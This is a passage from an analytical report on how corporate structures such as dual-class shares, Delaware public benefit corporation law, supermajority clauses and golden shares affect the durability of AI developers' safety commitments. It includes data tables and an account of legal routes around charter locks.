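Dual-class listings have become much more common. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted 37 among the 90 operating companies that listed in the United States in 2025, or 41%. The average since 1980 is 10%. Among technology companies it was 15 out of 31. (Adams and Ferreira, who leave out some complex structures, put the 2025 figure at about 35%.)

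Ritter also calculated what investors earned by buying at the end of the first day of trading and holding for up to three years. The last column below compares each group with companies of similar size and valuation.

| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average return | Against similar companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
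| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

The gap is large in technology and small elsewhere, which makes it hard to attribute to the votes themselves. Investors compete hardest to back the most promising founders, so those founders are best placed to demand extra votes. A few very large successes can also raise the average.

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) studied the value, rather than the returns, of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. Insiders at these companies held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the claim on profits. They measured value with Tobin's *q*, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Among dual-class companies, *q* was higher where insiders had a larger claim on profits and lower where they had more votes.

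Founders choose their own share structures, so this pattern could reflect the kind of company that adopts super-voting shares. The study tried to correct for this by predicting the structure from traits the company had when it listed, such as whether it bore a person's name. After the correction, the effect of votes almost disappeared, but the effect of the profit claim mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt the correction because a family name may affect a company's value in other ways. Most of the sample was also family and media companies, which have little in common with an AI developer.

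Later studies found that any advantage fades. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) matched 563 dual-class companies with single-class ones in the same industry and of similar size and profitability. At the end of the year of listing, average *q* was 3.20 for the dual-class group and 2.81 for the others. The dual-class companies stayed ahead until the sixth year and fell behind from the seventh. Only those with founders under 49 in charge had the early premium. Kim and Michaely (2019) followed 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015 and found a premium of about 9% among young companies, which also shrank with age. When companies listed for more than twelve years announced that they would give up their unequal votes, their shares rose by 4.4%, but the same announcement had no effect at younger companies.

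These data measure returns and market value, not safety. If a company takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster and no disaster occurs, it will look better by these measures than a company that paid to remove the risk.

A study by Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) is somewhat more relevant because it deals with appetite for risk. It covered 142 American companies that switched to two classes of stock between 1978 and 1998. Where insiders then sold a meaningful part of their equity, investment and profitability rose, but earnings also became more volatile. The proposed explanation is that controllers worry less about losses when less of their own wealth is in the company. That may be good for a cautious family firm, but it suggests that a founder whose company has a dangerous product could become more willing to gamble after selling shares and keeping the votes. The evidence is limited,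 though, because the study measured financial risk and the companies had chosen to switch.

### Would AI proposals pass without the founders?

Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet voted on several AI proposals in 2026. Neither company publishes results by class of share, but the effect of the founders' votes can be estimated. The Alphabet estimates come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, which assumes that every Class B share followed the board's advice and removes those votes. The same method can be applied to Meta by subtracting Zuckerberg's 3.4 billion votes from the votes against each proposal in the company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

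| Proposal | Support as counted | Estimate without founder or Class B votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta: report on use of data for AI | 10.1% | 32.5% |
| Meta: data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.1% |
| Alphabet: report on use of data for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
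| Meta: one vote per share | 26.4% | 84.7% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |

The founders' votes made the AI proposals look less popular than they were, but none would have passed even with those votes excluded. Outside investors overwhelmingly wanted equal voting rights. Their weaker support for the AI proposals suggests that founders aren't the only obstacle to stricter oversight of AI at these companies. It doesn't show how investors would vote on a costly safety measure, since the proposals mostly asked for reports on data and misinformation.

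A proposal of this kind may never reach a ballot at SpaceX. The company's bylaws require the proposer to have held 3% of the voting shares for six months, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price, and to solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 20% of the votes, so the proposer would have to solicit Musk.

### Succession and sunsets

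Super-voting control may outlast the founder and the founder's personal commitment to the mission. SpaceX lets Class B shares keep their ten votes after certain transfers within a family or to approved entities, so control could pass to heirs who have no interest in the mission. Anderson and colleagues (2023) found that founding families held the super-voting shares at 89% of the dual-class companies in a broad American index between 2001 and 2017. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's founder share, by contrast, lapses if too few of the founders remain.

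In 2017 the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued against letting super-voting rights last forever. A founder's special knowledge goes out of date, and the founder's stake usually shrinks, but the founder has little reason to give up control. Suppose a founder owns 10% of the equity and equal votes would make the company $1 billion more valuable. The founder would gain $100 million from equal votes, but would refuse them if control were worth more than that to the founder. If the stake falls to 5%, the gain is only $50 million, and the founder is more likely to refuse. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed a *time-based sunset*, a clause that ends the extra votes after a fixed period unless the other shareholders extend them.

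In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to SpaceX on behalf of pension funds and other large investors, the Council of Institutional Investors asked for a sunset on super-voting shares after seven years, but the prospectus did not include one. The matched study by Cremers and colleagues gives some support for seven years, because the average discount appeared at that point.

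Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, also law professors, replied in 2019 that any fixed date is arbitrary, because nobody knows at listing when a founder will stop being useful. They preferred triggers such as the founder's death or departure, or a fall in the founder's stake. But founders can usually decide when to transfer or sell shares. Kim and Michaely found that two-thirds of dual-class companies had some sunset, mostly of this kind, yet only 15% of those that listed between 1994 and 2015 had moved to equal votes by the end of the study. They suggested triggers that a controller cannot manipulate, such as the company's age or a periodic vote by the shareholders with fewer votes per share.

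The debate over super-voting shares is usually about shareholder value, but a safety mission changes it. An ordinary sunset clause hands control to investors on a set date, so the founder's control would protect a promise to put safety first only until then. Chemmanur and Jiao's idea of reducing a founder's votes after persistently poor performance would be worse, because caution that costs money can look like poor performance. A charter could instead pass control to a body bound to the mission when the founder leaves, but the founder would have to agree to that in advance.

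In their data on companies that listed between 2000 and 2025, Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that chief executives stay longer at dual-class companies than elsewhere. However, a founder who leaves an executive job can keep their votes, as Page and Brin have done.

### Duties of a controlling shareholder

Delaware law restrains a controlling shareholder mainly when that person stands to gain from a deal with the company. If a controlling founder sells another of their businesses to the company, a court may apply entire fairness, the strict test that the Trados directors faced. A company used to need approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders to avoid that test. *Considerations for implementing a multi-class share structure* (2025), a guide from the law firm Cooley, called it "simply not practical" to meet such conditions every year for a controlling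 chief executive's pay. In March 2025 the Delaware legislature made either approval sufficient for most deals, though not for buying out the other shareholders.

These rules protect the other investors' money. They would not normally apply to a founder who orders a reckless release but gets no special benefit from it.

Founders can also reincorporate the company in a state with weaker rules. SpaceX left Delaware for Texas in February 2024, soon after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla, which the Delaware Supreme Court later restored. Anyone who sues a SpaceX director for breach of duty must now prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. The bylaws bar class actions, and the charter leaves Musk free to compete with the company. Nevada also shields directors from most claims, and Dropbox, whose founder controls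 most of its votes, moved there in 2025. That year, the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to Tripadvisor's move to Nevada because the controller was not trying to escape any existing claim.

These moves cost the public some protection, even though shareholders are the ones who bring the lawsuits. In November 2025 Meta's directors agreed to a $190 million settlement with shareholders who accused them of failing to prevent violations of users' privacy. Under SpaceX's bylaws, shareholders would need 3% of the company, or about $53 billion of stock at the offering price, to bring a similar case on the company's behalf.

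## What the law of public benefit corporations requires of directors

Ordinary company law protects shareholders, and it helps outsiders only when their interests match those of shareholders. In 2013 Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC), the form used by Anthropic and by OpenAI's operating company, to make directors also consider other people. The rules take up eight short sections of the state's code, and they require less of directors than the name suggests.

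### The stated benefit and the three interests

The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* defines a PBC as a for-profit company that intends to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably. Its charter must name at least one specific benefit, which Section 362 defines as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders as such. The effect can be economic, scientific, cultural or religious, among other things, so almost any lawful business could name one. Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to the form in 2021. Its stated benefit is to make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

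The board must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. The statute does not rank the three or set a minimum weight for any. A company can add its own ranking, as OpenAI has done for safety decisions.

Section 365 gives directors a *safe harbour* that can protect their balancing decisions even when other people disagree with them. Such a decision satisfies a director's duties to the company and its shareholders if the director was informed, had no conflicting interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not count as a conflict unless it would be one at an ordinary company.

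A Delaware company's charter can also protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365, a director who has no conflict of interest but fails to meet the balancing requirement has not acted in bad faith or disloyally for the purposes of that protection, unless the charter provides otherwise.

### The first ruling on the duty

No Delaware court ruled on these duties for thirteen years, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Cook (2026) then did so in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.*, a case about MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

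In January 2025 MPower urgently needed cash to comply with the terms of its existing debt. Two investment funds held nearly $109 million of that debt and about a quarter of the stock. They offered $20 million in a deal that would also convert their debt into shares, raising their stake to about 85%. The conversion price ended up at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last funding round, in 2021. Shareholders with more than half of the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

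Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must try to get the shareholders the best price reasonably available. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because they must weigh other interests too. A court might still apply enhanced scrutiny, the middle standard of review, to how they balanced the interests. Cook left that question open because the safe harbour already protected the committee. The shareholders conceded that the committee's members were independent, and complained mainly that it had not searched hard enough for a better deal. That complaint concerned only one of the three interests, and a claim that PBC directors were uninformed has to address all three. Cook read the "ordinary, sound judgment" condition as a ban on *waste*, which a company commits only if it gets essentially nothing for what it gives up.

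The shareholders also argued that the committee had not balanced anything, but they raised this late and offered no supporting facts. They had not used their right to inspect the company's records. A plaintiff who did so and found no trace of balancing would have a better case. In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, an essay that appeared a month after the ruling, Latsonas (2026) complains that Delaware's courts have not defined what the balance requires. That complaint still largely holds, because the ruling does not describe a good balance.

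MPower's deal gave the two funds the right to appoint seven directors, along with vetoes over new shares, new debt, mergers and the hiring or firing of managers. PBC status did not prevent this, because section 361 applies ordinary company law to PBCs except where the PBC subchapter changes it, and the subchapter does not change who elects the board. A PBC can therefore be investor-controlled, founder-controlled or mission-controlled.

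### One delay and one release

Suppose two AI developers are PBCs with the same stated benefit, the safe development of AI. Each has a profitable new model with a flaw that would take six months to fix. The delay would cost shareholders $200 million but spare outsiders an expected $500 million of harm, none of which the company would have to pay for.

If a board treats a dollar of harm to outsiders as equivalent to *w* dollars of profit, it should delay when 500*w* > 200, or *w* > 0.4. The first board settles on 0.5 and delays, while the second settles on 0.3 and releases the model. Both read the safety team's findings and the financial forecasts before deciding, and record their reasons.

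Both boards have probably complied with the law. The directors were informed, and none had a conflict, even if several own stock. Neither decision was waste, since the first company gets a safer product for its $200 million and the second gets the money. The second board could add that an early release helps users, protects jobs and pays for safety research, all of which the statute lets it count. Real boards would also disagree about the size of the harm. If the second board estimated it at $150 million, it would release the model even if it valued outsiders' losses as highly as profit.

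The second board could lose the safe harbour if it never looked at the safety findings, or if a director had a large stake in a customer that needed the model immediately. Even then, a plaintiff would have to prove a breach, and a charter clause might rule out damages.

The form makes more difference to the first board, because PBC law makes caution easier to defend, though it does very little to require it. Directors of an ordinary company can also delay a product, but they need to connect the delay to the long-term interests of its shareholders, perhaps by pointing to the company's reputation. The first board can admit that it delayed for the sake of other people and that its shareholders will be worse off.

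### Who can enforce the balance

Someone harmed by the second company's model might be able to sue the company for the injury. They could not sue its directors for balancing badly, because under section 365 directors owe outsiders no duty based on the outsiders' interest in the stated benefit or in the company's conduct.

Only shareholders can bring that claim, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Open Casebook points out that Delaware sets no such minimum for shareholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary company.

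For large companies, the threshold for suing depends heavily on whether they are listed. Plaintiffs would need $2 billion of stock in an unlisted PBC worth $100 billion. If it listed at the same value, they would need only $2 million, or 0.002% of the company. A small fund or a wealthy individual could then sue over a reckless release, and an investor angry about a delay could do the same, though the safe harbour would remain.

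Section 367 bars any action to enforce the balance unless the plaintiffs hold the minimum stake, and the subchapter gives Delaware's attorney general no role. Latsonas nevertheless suggests that the attorney general could in principle sue as well. The attorney general had influence over OpenAI's restructuring because a nonprofit controlled the company and the state supervises charities. A PBC that no charity controls has no comparable supervisor.

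### What companies report

At least every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Section 366 requires the statement to include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses the objectives and standards and assesses the results, so an AI developer could measure its safety by the number of research papers it publishes rather than by how often its models fail dangerously. The company does not have to publish the statement or have a third party check it, though its charter or bylaws can require both.

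Start-ups have little reason to report more than the minimum. Cooley GO's *PBC Reporting*, a law firm's guide, advises them to keep their first reports "simple and minimally scoped" to avoid overextending themselves. Greg Curtis runs the nonprofit shareholder of Patagonia, a clothing company and one of the best-known PBCs. In an interview with Latsonas, he warned that the PBC form can slip into "greenwashing completely" and that managers have a lot of leeway in reporting on themselves.

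Research on report quality gives some support to these worries. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) described noncompliance among American benefit corporations and weak rules on what reports must contain. In Italy, which has a similar form of company, Riso's *Sustainable but Not Accountable* (2025) found that disclosure quality was generally low and that outside certification had little effect. The evidence from Minnesota is more encouraging about certification. *Mandatory ambiguity* (2026) used a language model to score, on five dimensions of quality, every report that the state's benefit corporations filed from 2016 to 2024. Companies certified by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses businesses' social and environmental performance, produced longer and better reports.

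The two findings on certification do not necessarily conflict, because the studies covered different legal systems and measured quality differently. Neither study tested whether companies with better reports did less harm. Researchers would struggle to repeat the Minnesota study in Delaware, where a company can send its statement to shareholders alone.

### Gaining and losing the status

A company becomes or stops being a PBC by amending its charter to add or remove a stated benefit. Until 2020 either change needed the votes of two-thirds of the shares. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still contained a section on the votes required. The original act of the Delaware General Assembly also gave shareholders appraisal rights when their company became a PBC, so those who objected could have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out.

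The 2020 amendment removed these special rules. The change now normally needs only a board proposal and approval by a simple majority of the voting stock. This made the form more attractive to listed companies such as Veeva, because a small group of objectors could no longer block a conversion or demand cash. It also made the commitment easier to abandon. Holders of 60% of a PBC's voting stock would have lost a vote to drop the public purpose in 2019, but would win it today if the board agreed to propose the change. At an investor-controlled PBC, the same investors can replace a board that refuses.

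Companies can restore the higher hurdle in their own charters. To find out how many do something similar, *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) compared the charters of all nineteen PBCs that were or had been listed, excluding blank-cheque companies, with those of similar ordinary companies. Some PBCs had several provisions that reinforced their commitment, some had none, and most fell in between. Those with more experienced law firms tended to have more such provisions. Dammann concludes that practice is still developing and that legislators should be slow to tighten the rules. A summary of the research, published under the same title by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2024), adds that investor pressure can make a PBC give up its social goals in practice without any amendment.

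A company can give up benefit corporation status without the public noticing at first, as Elon Musk's xAI did. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a Nevada state record, dates xAI's formation to March 2023. It was a benefit corporation under Nevada law, with a purpose of having a "material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that Nevada required a yearly outside assessment and a published report on the company's public impact. On paper, this was stricter than Delaware's rule. xAI ended the status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts that the public learned of the change the following year, when journalists found it in state filings.

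### When a nonprofit adopts the form

Most PBCs are businesses that add a public purpose to their pursuit of profit. OpenAI instead began with a public purpose. It was chartered in 2015 as "not organized for the private gain of any person", and its operating business became a PBC with ordinary shareholders in 2025. In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026; abstract on LexBlog), Andrew Muchin Goldblatt argues that the law doesn't work as intended when a mission-driven body uses it to legitimise profit.

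The safe harbour exists to protect directors who give up profit for a mission, but it also protects directors who start from a duty to put the mission first and then move towards profit. The second board in the example could not easily have justified its release under that duty, but as the board of a PBC it is probably safe. Goldblatt adds that charter clauses shielding directors from damages cover the decisions that most need policing. When a mission is as broad as benefiting humanity and profit is also a legitimate aim, there is no benchmark for testing how directors balance the two. Not For Private Gain, a 2025 letter from critics of the restructuring, similarly objected that the PBC's directors would have no duty to advance the charitable mission above all else.

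The argument fits the default statute better than it fits OpenAI. Fried and Reiter explain that OpenAI's directors must ignore investors on questions of safety and security. In the example, a board under that rule could not count the $200 million of lost profit as a reason to release the model. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said in a statement that the structure "requires primacy for safety and security" (Delaware News, 2025). Protection from damages also matters less at OpenAI because the Foundation can replace a director without proving anything in court.

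This reply does not cover decisions outside safety and security. Decisions such as which customers to serve, or how hard to push users towards a paid service, are still subject to the three-way balance, and somebody has to decide which questions count as safety. Goldblatt's concern about gradual commercial drift therefore still applies. He also doubts that even a stricter PBC law would help against steady commercial pressure that never triggers a formal check, or against a government that a private company cannot resist.

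The paper's example is Anthropic's confrontation with the US Department of Defense in February 2026. Anthropic resisted the government's demands at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which had the more elaborate structure, did not visibly do so. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leadership rather than to its corporate form. That may be right, but both companies are PBCs, so comparing them cannot show what the form contributes. Shareholders who are unwilling to risk that much business may sue leaders who are, and the safe harbour would help protect the directors who backed those leaders.

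## Supermajority rules, veto shares and the ways around them

A public benefit corporation can drop its public purpose by amending its charter, and a company with a stricter safety promise can delete that promise the same way. How long the promise lasts therefore depends on how hard the charter is to change. Founders can require more votes for a change than the law does, or give one shareholder a veto. Either can stop a direct amendment, but Delaware law allows several indirect ways to get the same result.

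### How a Delaware charter changes

Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board first adopts a resolution that sets out the proposed charter amendment and declares it advisable. The shareholders then vote, and the amendment normally needs a majority of all eligible votes, including those not cast. Open Casebook notes that shareholders cannot start the process, so a charter never changes against the board's will. The board can also abandon an amendment that shareholders have approved, if the resolution allows it.

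Because directors must propose any amendment, whoever controls the board can veto one without a special clause. Even investors with 90% of the votes cannot delete a safety clause if the directors refuse to propose the change. Investors can replace those directors at an investor-controlled company, but not at a mission-controlled one. An extra restriction on amendments at a mission-controlled company therefore mainly protects against the guardians, or the directors they chose, giving in to pressure.

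An amendment also needs the separate approval of a class of shares, even one that normally has no vote, if it would harm that class's "powers, preferences, or special rights" or change the number or par value of its authorised shares. Suppose a trust holds the only share in Class M, which elects three of a company's five directors. If the board proposed to abolish that right, the amendment would need a majority of Class M, so the trust could block it.

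The Delaware courts read this protection narrowly in a 2024 case about Fox and Snap. They held that holders of non-voting shares had no class vote on an amendment that shielded officers from damages for carelessness, because it did not alter a right specific to their class. On the same reasoning, the trust would probably get no class vote on deleting a safety clause that protects the public, so the charter has to give it that veto expressly.

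The wording of the trust's own right also matters. If the charter lets the trust elect "three directors" and the board grows from five seats to nine, the trust loses its majority. A right to elect "a majority of the directors" avoids this. The label on the shares can matter too. Troutman (2023), a law firm's commentary, describes a ruling that gave Class A common stockholders a separate vote on a proposal to increase the number of shares because the court regarded their stock as a class of its own.

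### How large a stake can block a change

A charter can require a supermajority for some or all amendments. If an amendment needs at least a fraction *q* of all votes, opponents with a fraction *b* can block it when *b* > 1 − *q*, because its supporters then have at most 1 − *b*, which is less than *q*.

| Share of all votes needed for a change | Stake that can block it |
| --- | --- |
| More than half | 50% |
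| Two-thirds | Just over 33.3% |
| 75% | Just over 25% |
| 85% | Just over 15% |
| 95% | Just over 5% |

A blocking stake can disappear when the company issues new shares. Suppose founders and staff loyal to the mission hold 20 of a company's 100 votes, and changing its safety clause takes 85% of the vote. They can veto a change. If the company then sells investors new shares with 40 votes, the loyal group's share falls to 20 of 140 votes, or 14.3%, and the other shareholders together can change the clause.

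A smaller issue would have been enough. If new votes equal a fraction *d* of the old total, the group's stake falls from *b* to *b*/(1 + *d*), and it loses the veto once *d* reaches *b*/(1 − *q*) − 1. Here that is 0.20/0.15 − 1, or one-third. A single financing round that sells 25% of the company to new investors issues that many shares.

A low limit on the number of shares the charter authorises may not protect the loyal group from dilution. At a company listed on a national exchange, the Delaware Code now lets shareholders raise the limit if more votes are cast for the increase than against it. If holders of 80 votes in 100 take part, 41 are enough, so the increase that makes dilution possible can be much easier to approve than a measure that needs 85%, the threshold that dilution undermines.

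In *Salama v. Simon*, a 2024 Delaware case, a shareholder argued that a company's charter still required a majority of all outstanding votes for such an increase. Since August 2026, the statute has provided that one common form of charter wording does not preserve that older, stricter requirement. A company that wants to keep it has to expressly opt out of the easier rule or require a higher vote.

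Low turnout makes an amendment harder to pass when the threshold is a share of all votes. If an amendment needs two-thirds of all votes and holders of 80% take part, its supporters must win 66.7/80, or 83.3%, of the votes cast. Opponents can block it with a little over 13.3% of all votes, because votes not cast count against the amendment. An 85% rule cannot be satisfied at 80% turnout, even if every vote cast is in favour. A listed company with many small shareholders could therefore make a clause permanent by accident.

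Non-voting shares usually aren't counted when a supermajority is calculated. If 60 of a company's 100 shares have no votes, a group with eight of the other 40 has 20% of the votes and a veto under the 85% rule, although it owns only 8% of the equity. Like Alphabet, the company can keep issuing non-voting shares without changing the balance of votes, as long as investors will buy them.

### Veto shares and steward-ownership

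A veto share, often called a *golden share*, makes its holder's consent a condition separate from the shareholder vote. The holder needs no minimum percentage of the votes, so issuing new shares cannot dilute the veto.

Golden shares are common in a movement called *steward-ownership*. Purpose Foundation's *Steward-ownership* (2021), a guide for lawyers, gives it two principles. People who work in the business or are closely tied to its mission keep control, which they cannot sell or bequeath, and profits serve the company's purpose instead of being an end in themselves. In the foundation's veto-share model, these stewards hold 99% of the votes, and an independent nonprofit holds 1% and a veto over changes to the company's articles, the European counterpart of a charter. The Purpose Foundation offers to hold the veto itself, so a small company doesn't have to pay to set up its own foundation.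 Impact Terms' *Steward ownership* lists the German search engine Ecosia and the Finnish company Sharetribe among the users of golden shares.

*Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2022) examines the American version, which starts with a Delaware public benefit corporation. Managers hold all the ordinary voting rights, and investors hold non-voting preferred stock with all the economic rights. An independent foundation can veto a sale of the company, a change in its social mission and certain other transformations. Ziel, an American clothing business, has this structure. Its founder, Marleen Vogelaar, said that finding investors had taken "a lot of time and energy". Many were reluctant to invest without a vote, and some worried about making a return.

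A foundation with only a golden share cannot replace the directors, so the managers control the company. The foundation could block the sale of a dangerous technology to a careless buyer but could not make the managers test the technology properly. Thomas similarly criticizes the model for protecting managers from investors without requiring them to put the mission first.

Thomas uses Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, as an example of what can happen without such a structure. Etsy went public in 2015 with a strong social mission. Two years later, after investors complained about slow growth, the board dismissed the chief executive. The company later disbanded the team that oversaw its mission and let an outside certification of its social performance lapse. Its share price rose by more than 2,100% under the new chief executive.

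A golden share alone would probably not have prevented much of what happened at Etsy, because a board can normally replace an executive or close a team without amending the charter or selling the company. Denying investors votes, the other half of the model, would have made more difference. A safety team is as vulnerable as Etsy's mission team was unless the charter also protects its budget or authority.

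### Germany's proposal for a permanent lock

EU countries have no dedicated legal form for steward-owned companies, so these companies have to adapt existing ones, according to Triodos' *Characteristics of steward-ownership*. Germany is considering a form that would build the lock into the law. Its governing parties promised one in their coalition agreement, and Verfassungsblog's *Konzept und Rahmen* (2026) dates the first official outline to 4 March 2026, after more than six years of debate.

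*Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), an outline from Germany's federal justice and finance ministries (BMJV and BMF), proposes a "company with locked assets". Such a company would have to retain its profits, and departing members would get back no more than they had put in. Members could not remove the lock by amending the articles or converting the company to another German legal form. They could move the company elsewhere in the EU only if it adopted a legal form with a comparable lock. If the company closed, any surplus would go to another company of the same kind or to the state.

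To stop hidden payouts, the ministries would also ban profit-linked pay for managers and loans whose return depends on the company's profits. An outside auditing association would check compliance.

The lock applies to money, so it would weaken the financial motive for a reckless release without setting any safety standard. Another suggestion in the outline, to let founders make other clauses unalterable, is more relevant to a safety mission. These could include clauses on the company's line of business or on whether anyone may sell it.

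The ban on profit-linked finance would make the form impractical for most developers of advanced AI, which need billions of dollars before they earn a profit. Financing is also a worry for smaller businesses. Deutscher Anwaltverein's *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), a submission by the German bar association, warns that financing would be harder, capital would be poorly allocated and a permanent guarantee would be dangerous. DIHK's *Rahmenkonzept des Bundesministeriums der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz* (2026), from the chambers of industry and commerce, calls the project the wrong priority for growth.

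In a July motion, *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* (2026), Beck, Tesfaiesus and other Green members of parliament asked the government for a bill to introduce the new form and permit profit-linked loans and bonuses. They argue that golden-share foundations are expensive, bureaucratic and legally uncertain, and they cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of 417 family businesses could imagine using the new form. In November the government was still only planning it, according to *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), a press release about one of the plan's critics.

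### Ways around a lock

A Delaware company can often achieve a result that one section of company law forbids by using a procedure that another section allows. The courts accept this under a doctrine called *independent legal significance*, which treats a step as valid if it satisfies the section under which it was taken. *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (Fioravanti, 2024) cites a classic pair of cases. In 1936 the state's Supreme Court refused to let a company amend its charter to cancel dividends it owed to preferred shareholders. Four years later it let another company cancel such dividends through a merger.

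The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, required two-thirds of the votes to amend or repeal certain articles. In 2024 its board proposed converting the company into a Nevada corporation with a different charter. The chief executive, Jeff Green, controlled about 49% of the votes, so a simple majority was almost certain, but two-thirds was not. A shareholder sued to enforce the higher threshold. The judge, Fioravanti, held that it applied only to amendments, whereas the conversion would end the company's existence as a Delaware corporation and replace its charter. He did not decide whether the conversion was fair to the other shareholders, which a court can consider separately.

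Founders who write a protective clause today cannot know what ways around it later legislation will open. When The Trade Desk listed in 2016, a conversion required the consent of every share, including non-voting ones. In 2022 the legislature reduced this to a simple majority. It also added a transitional rule that extends clauses restricting mergers to conversions, but only at companies incorporated before August of that year. The Trade Desk was incorporated before then, but its two-thirds clause did not mention mergers, so the rule did not extend it to conversions.

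In earlier cases, whether a shareholder vote on charter changes also covered mergers could depend on a few words. In *Warner* (1989), preferred shareholders had a vote on changes to their charter rights, but the court held that this did not cover a merger with the same effect. In 1992, a court ruled that adding "or otherwise" after "by amendment" was still too vague. In *Avatex* (1998), the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" were enough, and the Supreme Court recommended them to future drafters. In 1999, the delivery company UPS got around a supermajority clause that lacked this wording. It merged into a subsidiary and gave its shareholders stock in a new parent with a different charter, while the old charter technically stayed the same.

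A company can also keep its supermajority rule or veto share and move its valuable technology elsewhere. Delaware's default rule requires a shareholder vote on a sale of all or substantially all of the assets, so smaller sales may not need one. An AI developer's most dangerous asset may be the weights of one model, the numbers that training produced, which fit on a few storage drives. The developer could sell the weights, license them to a business with no safety mission, or put them in a subsidiary and sell shares in it. Unilever used a licensee to get around the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's.

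In *Stream TV*, the charter gave a class of shareholders a vote on any "sale, lease or other disposition" of substantially all the company's assets or intellectual property. The Delaware Supreme Court read this clause as broader than the default rule. A safety lock should probably be more specific and cover the weights of any model above a stated level of capability.

| Route | Why a lock on amendments may miss it | Drafting that closes it |
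| --- | --- | --- |
| Merger | The surviving company has a different charter | Cover changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise" |
| New parent company | The old charter stays unchanged in a subsidiary | Require any new parent to adopt the same lock |
| Reincorporation | A charter from another state replaces the old one | Name conversions and transfers to other states and countries |
| Asset sale | The buyer has not made the promise | Require consent for any disposal of listed assets, including sales in stages |
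| Licensing | The company still owns the technology | Require consent for exclusive licences and for any transfer of model weights |
| New subsidiary | The subsidiary has its own charter | Apply the lock to subsidiaries and require consent before they issue shares to outsiders |
| Amending the supermajority clause | A simple majority could repeal the rule first | Put the rule in the charter, where Delaware law requires the same greater vote to change it |

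The drafting has to be consistent throughout the charter. Courts enforce a supermajority requirement only if it is clear and unambiguous, so any doubt favours the people who want the change. The two-thirds clause in The Trade Desk's charter didn't mention mergers but another clause did, and Fioravanti took this as a sign that the drafters had left them out of the two-thirds clause on purpose.

### What a lock costs

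A supermajority rule blocks good changes as readily as bad ones. Suppose a charter forbids the release of any AI model that fails a particular safety test. Two years later, developers have learned to pass the test without making their models safer, and holders of 84% of the votes want a stricter one. Under an 85% rule, an investor with the other 16% can keep the old test in place. The charter could let a simple majority strengthen the clause and require 85% only to weaken it, but someone would then have to decide whether a new test strengthens or weakens the clause.

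If a trust's members choose their own successors and can veto any change to their powers, nobody else in the company can remove them, however badly they do the job. Thomas raises a similar concern about entrenched managers in the golden-share model.

One answer is to let shareholders override the trustees. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe how a supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, with a threshold that rises over time. As the company's outside lawyers, they defended this as a failsafe for a new and experimental arrangement. But shareholders can also use this power against good trustees, and are most likely to want to when the trustees' caution costs them money.

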